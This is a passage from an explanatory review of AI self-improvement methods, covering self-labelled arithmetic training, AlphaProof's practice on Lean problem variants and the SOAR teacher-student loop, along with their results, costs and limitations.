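In a real model, *a* varies. Lee and colleagues corrupted some of the labels in rounds 5 and 20 of units-first addition, then ran five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, above which its accuracy crashed. The threshold was higher in round 20 than in round 5.

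The type of error also made a large difference. In another test, the model still did well when random numbers of the right length replaced 80% of the newest labels, because the correct answers all followed one rule and the random ones followed none, leaving only that rule to learn. The model's own mistakes were more regular. It tended to drop digits near the end of the answer or get a digit wrong by one, and labels with these mistakes did more harm than equally inaccurate labels with random errors. As training went on, the model became less accurate on the sums it had originally mislabelled.

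### Filtering without an answer key

The loop worked without any filtering when numbers were written units first. When they were written in the ordinary order, performance began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer more than two characters shorter than the longest one in its batch. The loop then ran for 60 rounds, and accuracy stayed above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

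Even an imperfect filter can have this effect. In the toy calculation, removing half of the wrong labels would lower a from 1.5 to 0.75, and the error rate would settle at 0.4% instead of continuing to grow. This filter also works without correct answers, although it relies on a person knowing that sums of equally long numbers have answers of nearly equal length.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five agreed. This filters out most errors because models that get a long product wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

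The vote therefore depends on the models being different. It worked less well when all five models trained on the same self-labelled data. Giving one model five times as many unfiltered labels made the results worse. A vote among one model's own attempts, which some researchers use as the reward in reinforcement learning, lacks the variety that comes from separate training.

### How far each task went

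The table shows the main runs. The numbers of rounds for units-first addition and mazes follow from adding one digit or one step per round.

| Task | Range with correct labels | Range reached | Rounds | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 1–16 digits | 100 digits | 84 | None |
| Addition, ordinary order | 1–10 digits | 70 digits | 60 | Length |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 characters | Over 120 characters | About 100 | None |
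| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | 31 | Length and vote |
| Mazes | Routes of 1–9 steps | 30 steps | 21 | Vote |

Multiplication was the most fragile task. Going straight from 5-by-5-digit to 6-by-6-digit products worked badly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Even then, the model trained without filters got only 13.7% of 6-by-6 products right after seven rounds, while the model trained with both filters got nearly all of them right. The model also had to write out the intermediate sums. Without them, it couldn't handle even slightly longer products, so it couldn't produce usable training data for the next round.

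The mazes had no loops, so each had only one route from start to goal. A program can easily verify a route by checking that every move is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal. Lee and colleagues tried such a checker and found that a unanimous vote of three models did about as well.

The 30-step result is less impressive than it looks, because the number of junctions stayed at 30 while the routes grew. A 9-step route passes through 10 junctions and leaves 20 others where the model could go wrong. A 29-step route uses all 30, so the model no longer has to choose between branches, though it still has to follow a long chain through a shuffled list of connections. A second experiment, which kept the routes at nine steps and added three junctions per round, was a better test of search. The vote kept more than 99.7% of the labels correct, and without it performance gradually fell.

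A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Long chains of carries are therefore extremely rare in random sums, and a model could score very well without being able to handle them. Lee and colleagues tested for this after ten rounds of training, when the model had practised on sums of up to 19 digits. With the units digit first, it was nearly perfect even on chains of 20 carries. In the ordinary order, its accuracy on those chains fell to 80%.

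### Larger steps and larger models

As training went on, the model could solve sums further and further beyond the lengths it had practised. Lee and colleagues therefore extended the practice problems in each round to every length on which the model already scored above 99%, and progress sped up from round to round. If a model can always go 10% beyond its current length, it gets from 20 digits to 100 in 17 rounds, compared with 80 rounds at one digit per round. A faster schedule also cut the number of rounds needed to reach 10-by-10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19.

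For addition and copying, though, they chose the larger steps using accuracy on test problems with known answers. Without those answers, another method would be needed to determine how large a step is safe. Steps can also be too small to be worth the effort, and *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that moderate increases in difficulty are the most favourable.

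Starting from a pretrained language model also helped. Lee and colleagues repeated units-first addition with versions of Llama that had 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small transformer, and the larger one did best. These models had presumably seen plenty of arithmetic in their original training data, so size may not be the only reason. Each of their rounds also took more computation than the small transformer's. A round used about a twentieth as many examples, but the 1-billion-weight model needs roughly 70 times as much computation per example.

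### When the next length is out of reach

The method relies on the model already being good at the next length. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compositional Self-Improvement* that this can easily fail. They tried the same method on ordinary addition, with a transformer of the same size, the length filter and one extra digit per round. Their models trained on correct sums of 3 to 7 digits and could already do 8-digit sums. The models learned 9-digit sums in the first round and nothing longer in the next 15 rounds.

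From 10 digits on, most of the labels were wrong but had the right length, so the filter kept them. The experiment used only two starting models and no majority vote, and it began from shorter sums than the original, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. It suggests that reaching 70 digits took a good starting model as well as a good training method.

Shin and colleagues got much further by having the model label long sums in pieces. For 1133 + 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins the results to make 3377. Joining gives the wrong answer if the right-hand piece produces a carry. For 1160 + 2245, joining 33 and 105 gives 33105 instead of 3405, so the researchers discarded such sums. After eight rounds, the model was at least 97% accurate at every length up to 23 digits.

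The difference was just as large in a more practical task. Shin and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion weights to write chains of two to six text-processing commands. It reached 83–94% accuracy when it trained on labels assembled from single commands, but no more than 11% when it trained on its own labels for whole chains. In both tasks, people supplied the rule for splitting the problem and joining the answers.

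### One procedure for every length

The procedure for adding two numbers on paper is the same in every column, whether the numbers have 10 digits or 100. Over the 84 rounds of training, the transformer therefore learned to apply that procedure reliably over longer and longer stretches of text, and probably learned very little new arithmetic.

Networks with a different design may not need this training if they learn the exact procedure for addition from short sums. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), such networks trained on sums of at most 3 digits, and several could then add 5,000-digit numbers without any self-labelled practice.

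*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that self-labelling can extend a fixed procedure. The proof covers a very simple transformer on tasks like following a ball under a row of cups while someone shuffles them. Each stage of training on its own worked answers lets the model follow twice as many shuffles, up to a maximum length built into the setting. The addition run showed no sign of such a limit up to 100 digits, but there could be one beyond that.

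People also did much of the work that would be hard in other subjects. They chose the task, supplied millions of correct answers to start from, designed the filters and decided what the model should practise next. That last decision is trivial for addition, because the next problem is just one digit longer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for mathematics in general or for ordinary language. A hard integral, for example, may need a substitution that none of the easier ones used, so length alone doesn't measure its difficulty.

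## AlphaProof: training on variants of one Olympiad problem

Olympiad problems have no simple measure of difficulty, such as a digit count, that a program can raise one step at a time. Two problems on the same subject may need completely different ideas, and it is hard to predict whether solving one will help with the other. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, deals with this by practising on hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem it has to solve. It chooses which variants to attempt most often based on its own successes and failures. In July 2024, it used this method to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method sixteen months later.

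### Lean as the checker

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A proof is usually a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A tactic might start an induction, apply a known theorem or hand some algebra to an automatic solver. When nothing remains to be proved, a part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof. Unlike LADDER's numerical check, this check has no margin of error, and it rejects a proof with any wrong step, even if the conclusion is correct.

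One of the problems AlphaProof solved, from the 2020 Olympiad, takes numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two main steps. The first applies a standard inequality between weighted averages to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second uses an automatic solver for polynomial inequalities, with a few hints, to prove the rest.

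Lean guarantees only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, so if someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, AlphaProof may find a valid proof of a different problem.

### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion weights. It reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need. DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

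The network suggests six tactics at a time. Lean runs them and discards any that fail, and the others lead to new states, which form a growing tree. To decide where to go next from a state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Q is larger when the proof seems closer to completion. With the published settings, it is about 0.96 when an estimated five steps remain and 0.61 when an estimated fifty remain. P reflects how highly the network rates the tactic, N(s) counts earlier visits to all the tactics available in that state, and N(s, a) counts visits to this one. The factor c sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks each time the search uses a tactic, so the search eventually tries the ones it has neglected.

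Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof, as induction does with its base case and inductive step. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, because the attempt fails if any part is left unproved.

### General training on 80 million statements

AlphaProof takes its basic design from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but AlphaProof needed many different statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many translations of each problem, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

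Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 past IMO problems, the translator got 60% right on a single try. But AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem, because it is still a mathematical statement. For each attempt, the system randomly chose to try to prove either the statement or its negation, and Lean checked both kinds of proof in the same way.

Training made the network more likely to choose the tactics used in successful proofs and disproofs, and ignored failed attempts. As with GRPO, the network learned nothing from problems that the agent never solved, so a program called the matchmaker chose statements according to the agent's recent results. It gave full weight to new statements and to those that the agent solved only some of the time. Statements that the agent repeatedly failed to solve got a tenth of that weight, and those it reliably proved got a thousandth.

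The main training took about 80,000 TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU days.

### Writing variants of one problem

For problems that remain unsolved after a long search, AlphaProof uses test-time training on variants. Gemini writes the variants, guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of a problem and a variant. The examples illustrate strategies that mathematicians use when they are stuck. For the 2020 inequality, such variants might include:

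- **A simplification:** prove that (a + 2b)aᵃbᵇ < 1 when a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1.
- **A lemma:** prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1, which is what remains after the first step of AlphaProof's proof.
- **An analogue:** prove the inequality with a³ + b³ + c³ + d³ in place of aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ.
- **A generalisation:** prove the original inequality without assuming that a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d.

These are illustrations, not variants that Gemini wrote. The generalisation is false, because the left side approaches 4 as d approaches 1. Unlike LADDER's unsolvable integrals, a false statement is still useful practice because the agent can learn by disproving it.

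Gemini writes some variants one at a time and others in related sets, such as the steps of a possible proof. A conventional program adds more by systematically changing the target's assumptions or conclusion. Lean filters out anything that isn't a well-formed statement. The system then generates further variants from the promising ones, including those whose text closely resembles the target, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates, it has hundreds of thousands of variants for each target, compared with about 800 per question in LADDER's test-time step.

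A copy of the general agent then trains on the variants and the target together. The matchmaker limits the copy to a short search at first and doubles the limit after each failure. A quarter of the training examples come from Mathlib and the general agent's earlier work, which presumably helps the copy keep its general skills. Once the copy proves the target, the system stops working on the target and its variants.

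The matchmaker favours variants that the agent solves some of the time, so nobody has to sort them by difficulty. As the agent improves, it can move on to harder ones. But Gemini writes all the variants before this training starts and gets no feedback on which ones helped. In a later long run in formal theorem proving, a fixed generator eventually ran out of useful problems.

### The gain over search alone

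Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had written in Lean. The miniF2F test set comes from high-school contests. The IMO set has 258 past problems, none of them in geometry, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from an American contest for undergraduates.

| Method | Average computing per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
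| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compared with the 12-hour search, the longest training on variants added 1.9 percentage points on miniF2F, 14.6 on the IMO set (about 38 more problems) and 16.7 on the Putnam set (about 32 more). This training used 500 TPU days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU days for the IMO set alone, which is more than AlphaProof's entire main training.

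The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from practising on variants, because that method used 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search. Search was also still improving. Extending it 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, had added 10.5 points on the IMO set and 11.5 on the Putnam set. If search had continued to gain the same number of points with each doubling, it would have reached about 56% and 53% at 500 TPU days, not far below the 58.3% and 56.1% for training on variants. The gains from search may well have slowed before then, and Hubert and colleagues argue that their method often finds proofs that more search would not. Measuring how often would require a search that used the same amount of computing as training on variants.

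In the benchmark runs, the agent also trained on variants of many target problems at once, so it may have solved some problems because it practised on variants of others, or because it trained for longer. The variants do seem to matter, since Hubert and colleagues report that the number and quality of variants affected the results.

The gains varied by subject. Hubert and colleagues report in their article's supplement that the longest training on variants raised the score over the 12-hour search from 53.1% to 72.6% on IMO algebra and from 61.3% to 75.7% on number theory. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, the score rose only from 13.5% to 20.3%. One possible reason is a shortage of good practice material, since the automatic translator was right on only a third of the combinatorics problems in its IMO test, compared with 81% in algebra.

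### The 2024 Olympiad

Past Olympiad problems are an imperfect test because AlphaProof's original training text may have included discussions of them. The 2024 contest avoided this difficulty because DeepMind froze the system before the problems came out. That system was an earlier version of AlphaProof that used a similar method.

AlphaProof attempted the five problems that weren't geometry. It proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 but failed on Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest in the contest. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants. Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, according to Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

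Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all three proofs full marks. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

All three of AlphaProof's problems required finding an answer as well as proving it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

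### How much AlphaProof did alone

Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand. The manual translation may not have been essential for the three problems AlphaProof solved, because DeepMind's automatic translator also produced correct versions of them in a side experiment, though someone would still have had to confirm that they were correct. Problem 5 was hard even for the experts, who failed to translate it on the first day.

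Gemini's help was harder to replace. It suggested the answers and wrote most or all of the kinds of variant that require mathematical judgement. A good set of lemmas can provide much of a proof, so some of the insight may have come from Gemini. But AlphaProof improved by training on proofs it found itself, using problems from another model whose weights stayed fixed. It wasn't copying solutions from a stronger prover, since Hubert and colleagues note that IMO problems were still beyond language models working alone.

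AlphaProof also doesn't accumulate what it learns from this practice, because training for each new target starts again from the general agent. Days of practice on Problem 6 therefore don't help with the next Olympiad. In the pooled benchmark runs, one agent practised for many targets together, but someone still had to supply those targets.

### Gold medals without a proof assistant

Within a year, models that wrote proofs in ordinary language had surpassed the 2024 result. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold-medal level in 2025, with full marks on five of the six problems. Its account emphasises checking proofs and choosing which one to submit. It doesn't mention training on variants of the contest problems, but it is too brief to rule that out.

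Much more is known about NVIDIA's system, which Moshkov and colleagues built for the 2026 Olympiad. They had trained one of its models by reinforcement learning on 9,597 existing problems, all of which it could solve in one to three of four attempts. The weights didn't change during the contest. For each problem, three models produced 384 proofs between them, and two of the models then judged each proof 16 times in total. Once a proof received 16 favourable judgements, the system stopped looking for better ones. Otherwise, the models used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to eight rounds.

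The system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, and found every proof it submitted within 100 minutes. But without Lean, it couldn't reliably tell when a proof was wrong. It overrated its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, and the official graders gave each only one point.

### Later work with Lean

Lean is still useful for checking the output of general models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI's August 2026 results on ten open problems all came with Lean certificates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, is the general coding agent Claude Code with tools for using Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). The same paper lists only two provers, AlphaProof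 and an extension of Kimina-Prover, as using test-time reinforcement learning.

In *Eureka* (2026), a general open-weight model from DeepSeek proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, using Lean's feedback but no task-specific training. AlphaProof proved 56.1% of the 189 problems that DeepMind took from the same collection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a newer model may have seen more of the published solutions, but the gap is very large.

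DeepMind has continued to use the AlphaProof name for systems built around agents. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. This work did not test training on variants.

AlphaProof Nexus is a newer DeepMind system in which Gemini plans and writes a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the original AlphaProof can fill in missing steps. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. They didn't train on variants, because they preferred to use the computing power for Gemini.

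Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on those nine problems. A basic loop of Gemini and Lean solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's search alone solved none, and the basic loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none. The strength of the general model therefore mattered more than the specialised prover. The researchers tested only AlphaProof's search, so it remains unknown whether AlphaProof could have solved any of the nine by training on variants. At the chip price their figures imply, 500 TPU days would cost about $26,000 per problem, while the successful Nexus runs cost a few hundred dollars each.

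## SOAR: a teacher copy rewarded for the student's progress

In LADDER and AlphaProof, the model that wrote the variants got no feedback on which ones had helped. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of feedback in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They asked whether a model can write useful practice for problems it fails in all 128 attempts. Their method, SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), uses two copies of one model. One copy, the teacher, writes questions with answers, and the other, the student, trains on them. The teacher earns a reward only if the student then does better on real hard problems.

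The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from the same family as the small model in LADDER. The teacher had a harder task than LADDER's generator, because it was never shown the hard problems and no program checked its answers. The researchers prompted it for an original, challenging problem and listed seven areas of school mathematics. They left out sample questions because the teacher often copied them in early trials.

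### What failing 128 times means

The hard problems came from three mathematics collections: MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench. Sundaram and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each problem 128 times and kept the ones it never solved. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each remaining set for training and half for testing.

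These sets include problems that the model solves very rarely, as well as any it can't solve at all. If the model solved a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it would still fail 128 times in a row about 53% of the time. When the researchers retested the untrained model on the MATH test half, 0.3% of its attempts were correct, and it solved 7.5% of the problems at least once in 32 tries.

This also means that direct training on the hard problems still has a weak signal. If the training half is like the test half, about one in 13 groups of 32 attempts will contain a correct answer.

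### One round of the two loops

The outer loop trains the teacher, and each of its rounds contains many short runs of an inner loop that trains students:

1. The teacher writes 256 question-answer pairs, and a program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current student train on each set for 10 steps. Each step uses eight questions, with 32 attempts at each, and treats the teacher's answers as correct.
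3. Every copy then attempts the same 64 problems, drawn at random from the hard training problems.
4. The reward for a set X is R(X) = Acc(after) − Acc(before), the student's change in accuracy on those 64 problems, averaged over the four copies.
5. The teacher's weights change to favour the sets with higher rewards. The student copies go back to their starting weights.

The teacher's update resembles GRPO, but compares each set's reward with the average of the other three. Suppose the current student solves 1 of the 64 hard problems before practice. One round might then go like this:

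| Set | Hard problems solved by the four copies | Average | Reward | Reward minus the average of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 3, 3 | 3.5 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| B | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | +0.016 | +0.005 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.016 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.008 | −0.026 |

The update makes the teacher more likely to write questions like those in A and, slightly, B. It makes questions like those in C less likely, even though they did no harm, because the other sets did better on average. All 64 questions in a set get the same reward, so a useless question in set A gets as much credit as a good one, and the teacher can learn to tell them apart only over many rounds.

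SOAR occasionally replaces the students' original weights with those of an improved student, so that the teacher has to write for a better student. It averages the rewards of all four sets over the last three rounds, and when this average exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new baseline. In the example, the average for the round is 0.012. If the previous two rounds were similar, SOAR would promote one of the students that solved three problems. It picks a student with a middling score because the one that solved five may just have been lucky. From then on, a set whose students solve only three of the 64 problems earns no reward.

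The threshold of 0.01 equals 0.64 of a problem out of 64. Because the loop depends on such small differences, each round needs 16 students. In one run on HARP, the teacher's reward climbed between rounds 18 and 27, which led to the first promotion, then dropped because the new baseline was harder to beat. It climbed again between rounds 80 and 86, which led to the second. Each run lasted 200 rounds, the most the researchers' computing budget allowed, and none had more than four promotions.

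### Results on the hard problems

Sundaram and colleagues tested the promoted student directly. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on the hard training problems together with the "promotion questions", the sets of questions that had led to promotions. The table gives percentages on the test halves. SOAR's OlympiadBench results come from a teacher trained on HARP, because OlympiadBench was not used to train any teacher.

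| Model | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@1 | HARP pass@32 | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| SOAR: promoted student | 1.0 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 11.8 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| SOAR: hard problems and promotion questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
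| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 real MATH problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 | 0.9 | 13.1 |

The researchers report that training with promotion questions gave about four times the pass@1 and twice the pass@32 of direct training on the hard problems in MATH, though the rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4 for pass@1. On HARP, the ratios are about 2 and 1.5. These multiples start from a very low base. Of the 360 MATH test problems, the student trained with promotion questions solved about six on a single try, compared with about two after direct training. With 32 tries, it solved about 68, compared with 35 after direct training.

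The promoted student never trained on the hard problems. It trained for only a few dozen steps, on at most 256 of the teacher's questions, yet its pass@32 was almost as high as that of the student that also trained on the hard problems. That is very little training for learning new mathematics, so the practice more likely made the model better at using what it already knew, which is a form of sharpening. Sundaram and colleagues similarly describe SOAR in their summary as a way to reach knowledge that the model already has but that direct training can't reach.

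The promotion questions came from runs with several promotions, which could have inflated the results, but a broader test makes this unlikely. For each collection, the researchers took 128 new questions from each of four trained teachers, chosen to include some from less successful runs. Students trained on these questions reached a pass@32 of 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, close to the results in the table.

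### Did the teacher need training?

An untrained teacher's questions also helped. On MATH, students who practised on them did better than students trained only on the hard problems. The best of them roughly matched students with a SOAR teacher, but their results varied more from run to run and were worse on average. On OlympiadBench, the difference between trained and untrained teachers was much smaller. SOAR seems mainly to have made the teacher more reliable at writing the kind of question it could already write.

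Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers without the hard problems, using an intrinsic reward that depends only on how the student does on the practice questions. The reward was 0 if none of the student's attempts matched the teacher's answer, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that matched. Practice on these teachers' questions gave a pass@32 of 14.1% on MATH, 9.6% on HARP and 9.1% on OlympiadBench. One of the three teachers produced little or no progress on any of the three collections.

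This is good evidence that SOAR's reward works better than this alternative. But the researchers describe the alternative as favouring questions of moderate difficulty, which doesn't quite match the formula. A question the student solves once in 32 attempts gets a reward of 0.97, while one it solves half the time gets 0.5. A reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, as in the programming study by Yoshiyama and colleagues, might have done better.

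Real problems from MATH were generally better practice than SOAR's questions, but real problems from HARP were not always. On MATH, the promotion questions produced about 75% of the pass@32 gain that came from practising on 6,750 real MATH problems, and on HARP they produced about half. For pass@1, the shares were about half on MATH and a quarter on HARP. A random 128 MATH problems beat the promotion questions on MATH and OlympiadBench and nearly matched them on HARP. A random 128 HARP problems also beat the promotion questions on MATH, but did worse at pass@32 on HARP (8.7% against 12.3%) and OlympiadBench (10.6% against 12.0%). Neither random set was chosen to lead up to the hard problems, so the success of the MATH set suggests that varied questions can work about as well without being tailored to the hard ones, though the HARP results show that the choice of collection matters. SOAR is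 therefore most interesting for subjects where no collection like MATH exists.

### What the loop cost

Each SOAR run used 32 high-end NVIDIA chips for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 chip-hours. Training one fresh student on the questions it found took about 96 chip-hours, so the search for good questions took 16 to 20 times as many chip-hours as the training.

Sundaram and colleagues therefore gave direct training more computing power, with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32. On MATH, it then scored 1.4% at pass@1 and 12.4% at pass@32, compared with 1.7% and 18.9% with promotion questions. They conclude that extra computing doesn't reproduce SOAR's gains. The gap at pass@32 supports this, but direct training still used far less computing than SOAR, even with four times as many attempts. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7.4 points for direct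 training and 5.3 for the promotion questions. Training for longer wouldn't have helped, because scores from direct training fell in the later stages.

The loop was also fragile. When the teacher wrote the question first and the answer in a separate step, no run got beyond one promotion, and students reached a pass@32 of only 8% to 11% on MATH. All the published results are for a model with 3 billion weights. Sundaram mentions similar trends at 8 billion in the slides for a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, but gives no figures.

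Most of SOAR's computation goes into training 16 students to score four sets of questions. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit of each question without a separate training run. It computes the direction in which training on the question would move the solver's weights, and the direction that would raise the solver's accuracy on a small set of real problems. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. With Qwen3-8B-Base as both generator and solver, accuracy rose by more than 20% relative to the untrained model on several hard benchmarks. The trained generator also produced better practice questions for mathematics and coding than a fixed generator four times its size.

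*INFUSER* also differs from SOAR in that its generator works from textbook passages. The estimate covers only the next training step, so it could undervalue a question whose benefit appears later.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes an even simpler test, which puts the easier problems and their solutions into the student's prompt and checks whether the student then does better on the harder problem. Stronger models write the easier problems, so this is distillation, but the same test could be used with a model's own questions.

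### Practice questions with wrong answers

Most of the answers SOAR's teacher wrote were wrong. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each question was well posed (complete and solvable) and whether its answer was correct. They also calculated a diversity score, an estimate of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains.

| Source of the questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Diversity score |
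|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher with the intrinsic reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

One promotion question asks for the area of a 1-metre-wide path around a 15-by-8-metre garden, and the teacher correctly answers 50 square metres. Another asks for the value of x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y², and the teacher answers 3, although x depends on y.

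The researchers conclude from results like these that the structure of a question matters more than the correctness of its answer. Their main evidence is that the teachers with the intrinsic reward gave more correct answers but helped students less. But those teachers' questions were also much less varied, which may be why they helped less. SOAR also made its teacher's answers more accurate as well as its questions clearer, so correctness may have contributed to the gains.

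The student's training rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The student earns 120 points for matching the teacher's answer, 10 or 20 for a different answer in the required format, and nothing otherwise. If the teacher's answer is wrong and none of the student's 32 attempts match it, the student can learn something about formatting but nothing about mathematics, so the question is wasted but does little harm. If a third of the answers in a set of 64 questions are correct, about 21 questions are still useful.

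The greater danger is that the student makes the same mistake as the teacher, which is quite likely since they began as copies, and that training then reinforces it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the effect of such errors depends on J, the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If J is positive, errors mainly slow learning, and if J is negative, the student increasingly gives wrong answers. If a third of the teacher's answers are right, and 5% of the student's wrong attempts match the teacher's answer, J is about 0.28, so the student should still improve, but more slowly.

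Experiments that train models on wrong answers give less reason for confidence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the kind of shared mistake that SOAR risks. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50% and learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. In SOAR, which used Llama, about two-thirds of the answers were wrong.

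*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on noisy answers showed signs of collapse on AIME problems after 400 steps, while models trained the same way on clean answers kept improving.

SOAR's students may have escaped this because they spent so little time on the teacher's questions. On MATH, the fresh students practised on them for 64 steps and then switched to real problems with correct answers. On HARP, they practised on both kinds together. Sundaram and colleagues don't report correcting the wrong answers and retraining on the same questions, which would show how much correctness matters.

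### Is writing practice a separate skill from solving?

Sundaram and colleagues argue that the ability to write useful practice problems is separate from the ability to solve the hard problems. Their evidence is that the trained teacher was itself no better at solving the hard MATH problems than the untrained model.

The experiment shows that a teacher can write practice questions that help with the hardest problems without being able to solve those problems reliably. It does not show that writing questions and solving them are fully independent abilities. The teacher trained only on writing questions, so there was little reason for its solving to improve, and a model that knew no algebra would presumably write poor algebra questions. Measuring how closely the two abilities are linked would require comparing teachers of different mathematical strength.

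It also isn't clear that the teacher was writing stepping stones. A stepping stone usually contains part of the idea needed to solve a particular problem, as a lemma does for a proof. SOAR's teacher never saw the target problems, so it couldn't aim at particular ones. It could only learn which kinds of question helped on average, and random MATH problems helped about as much as its questions did.

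*GASP* (2026), which uses programming problems, does show the teacher a hard target problem and asks for an easier variant. The teacher then writes a harder version of that variant without seeing the original again, so that it raises the difficulty gradually and doesn't just copy the original's surface features.

### Which practice problems help most

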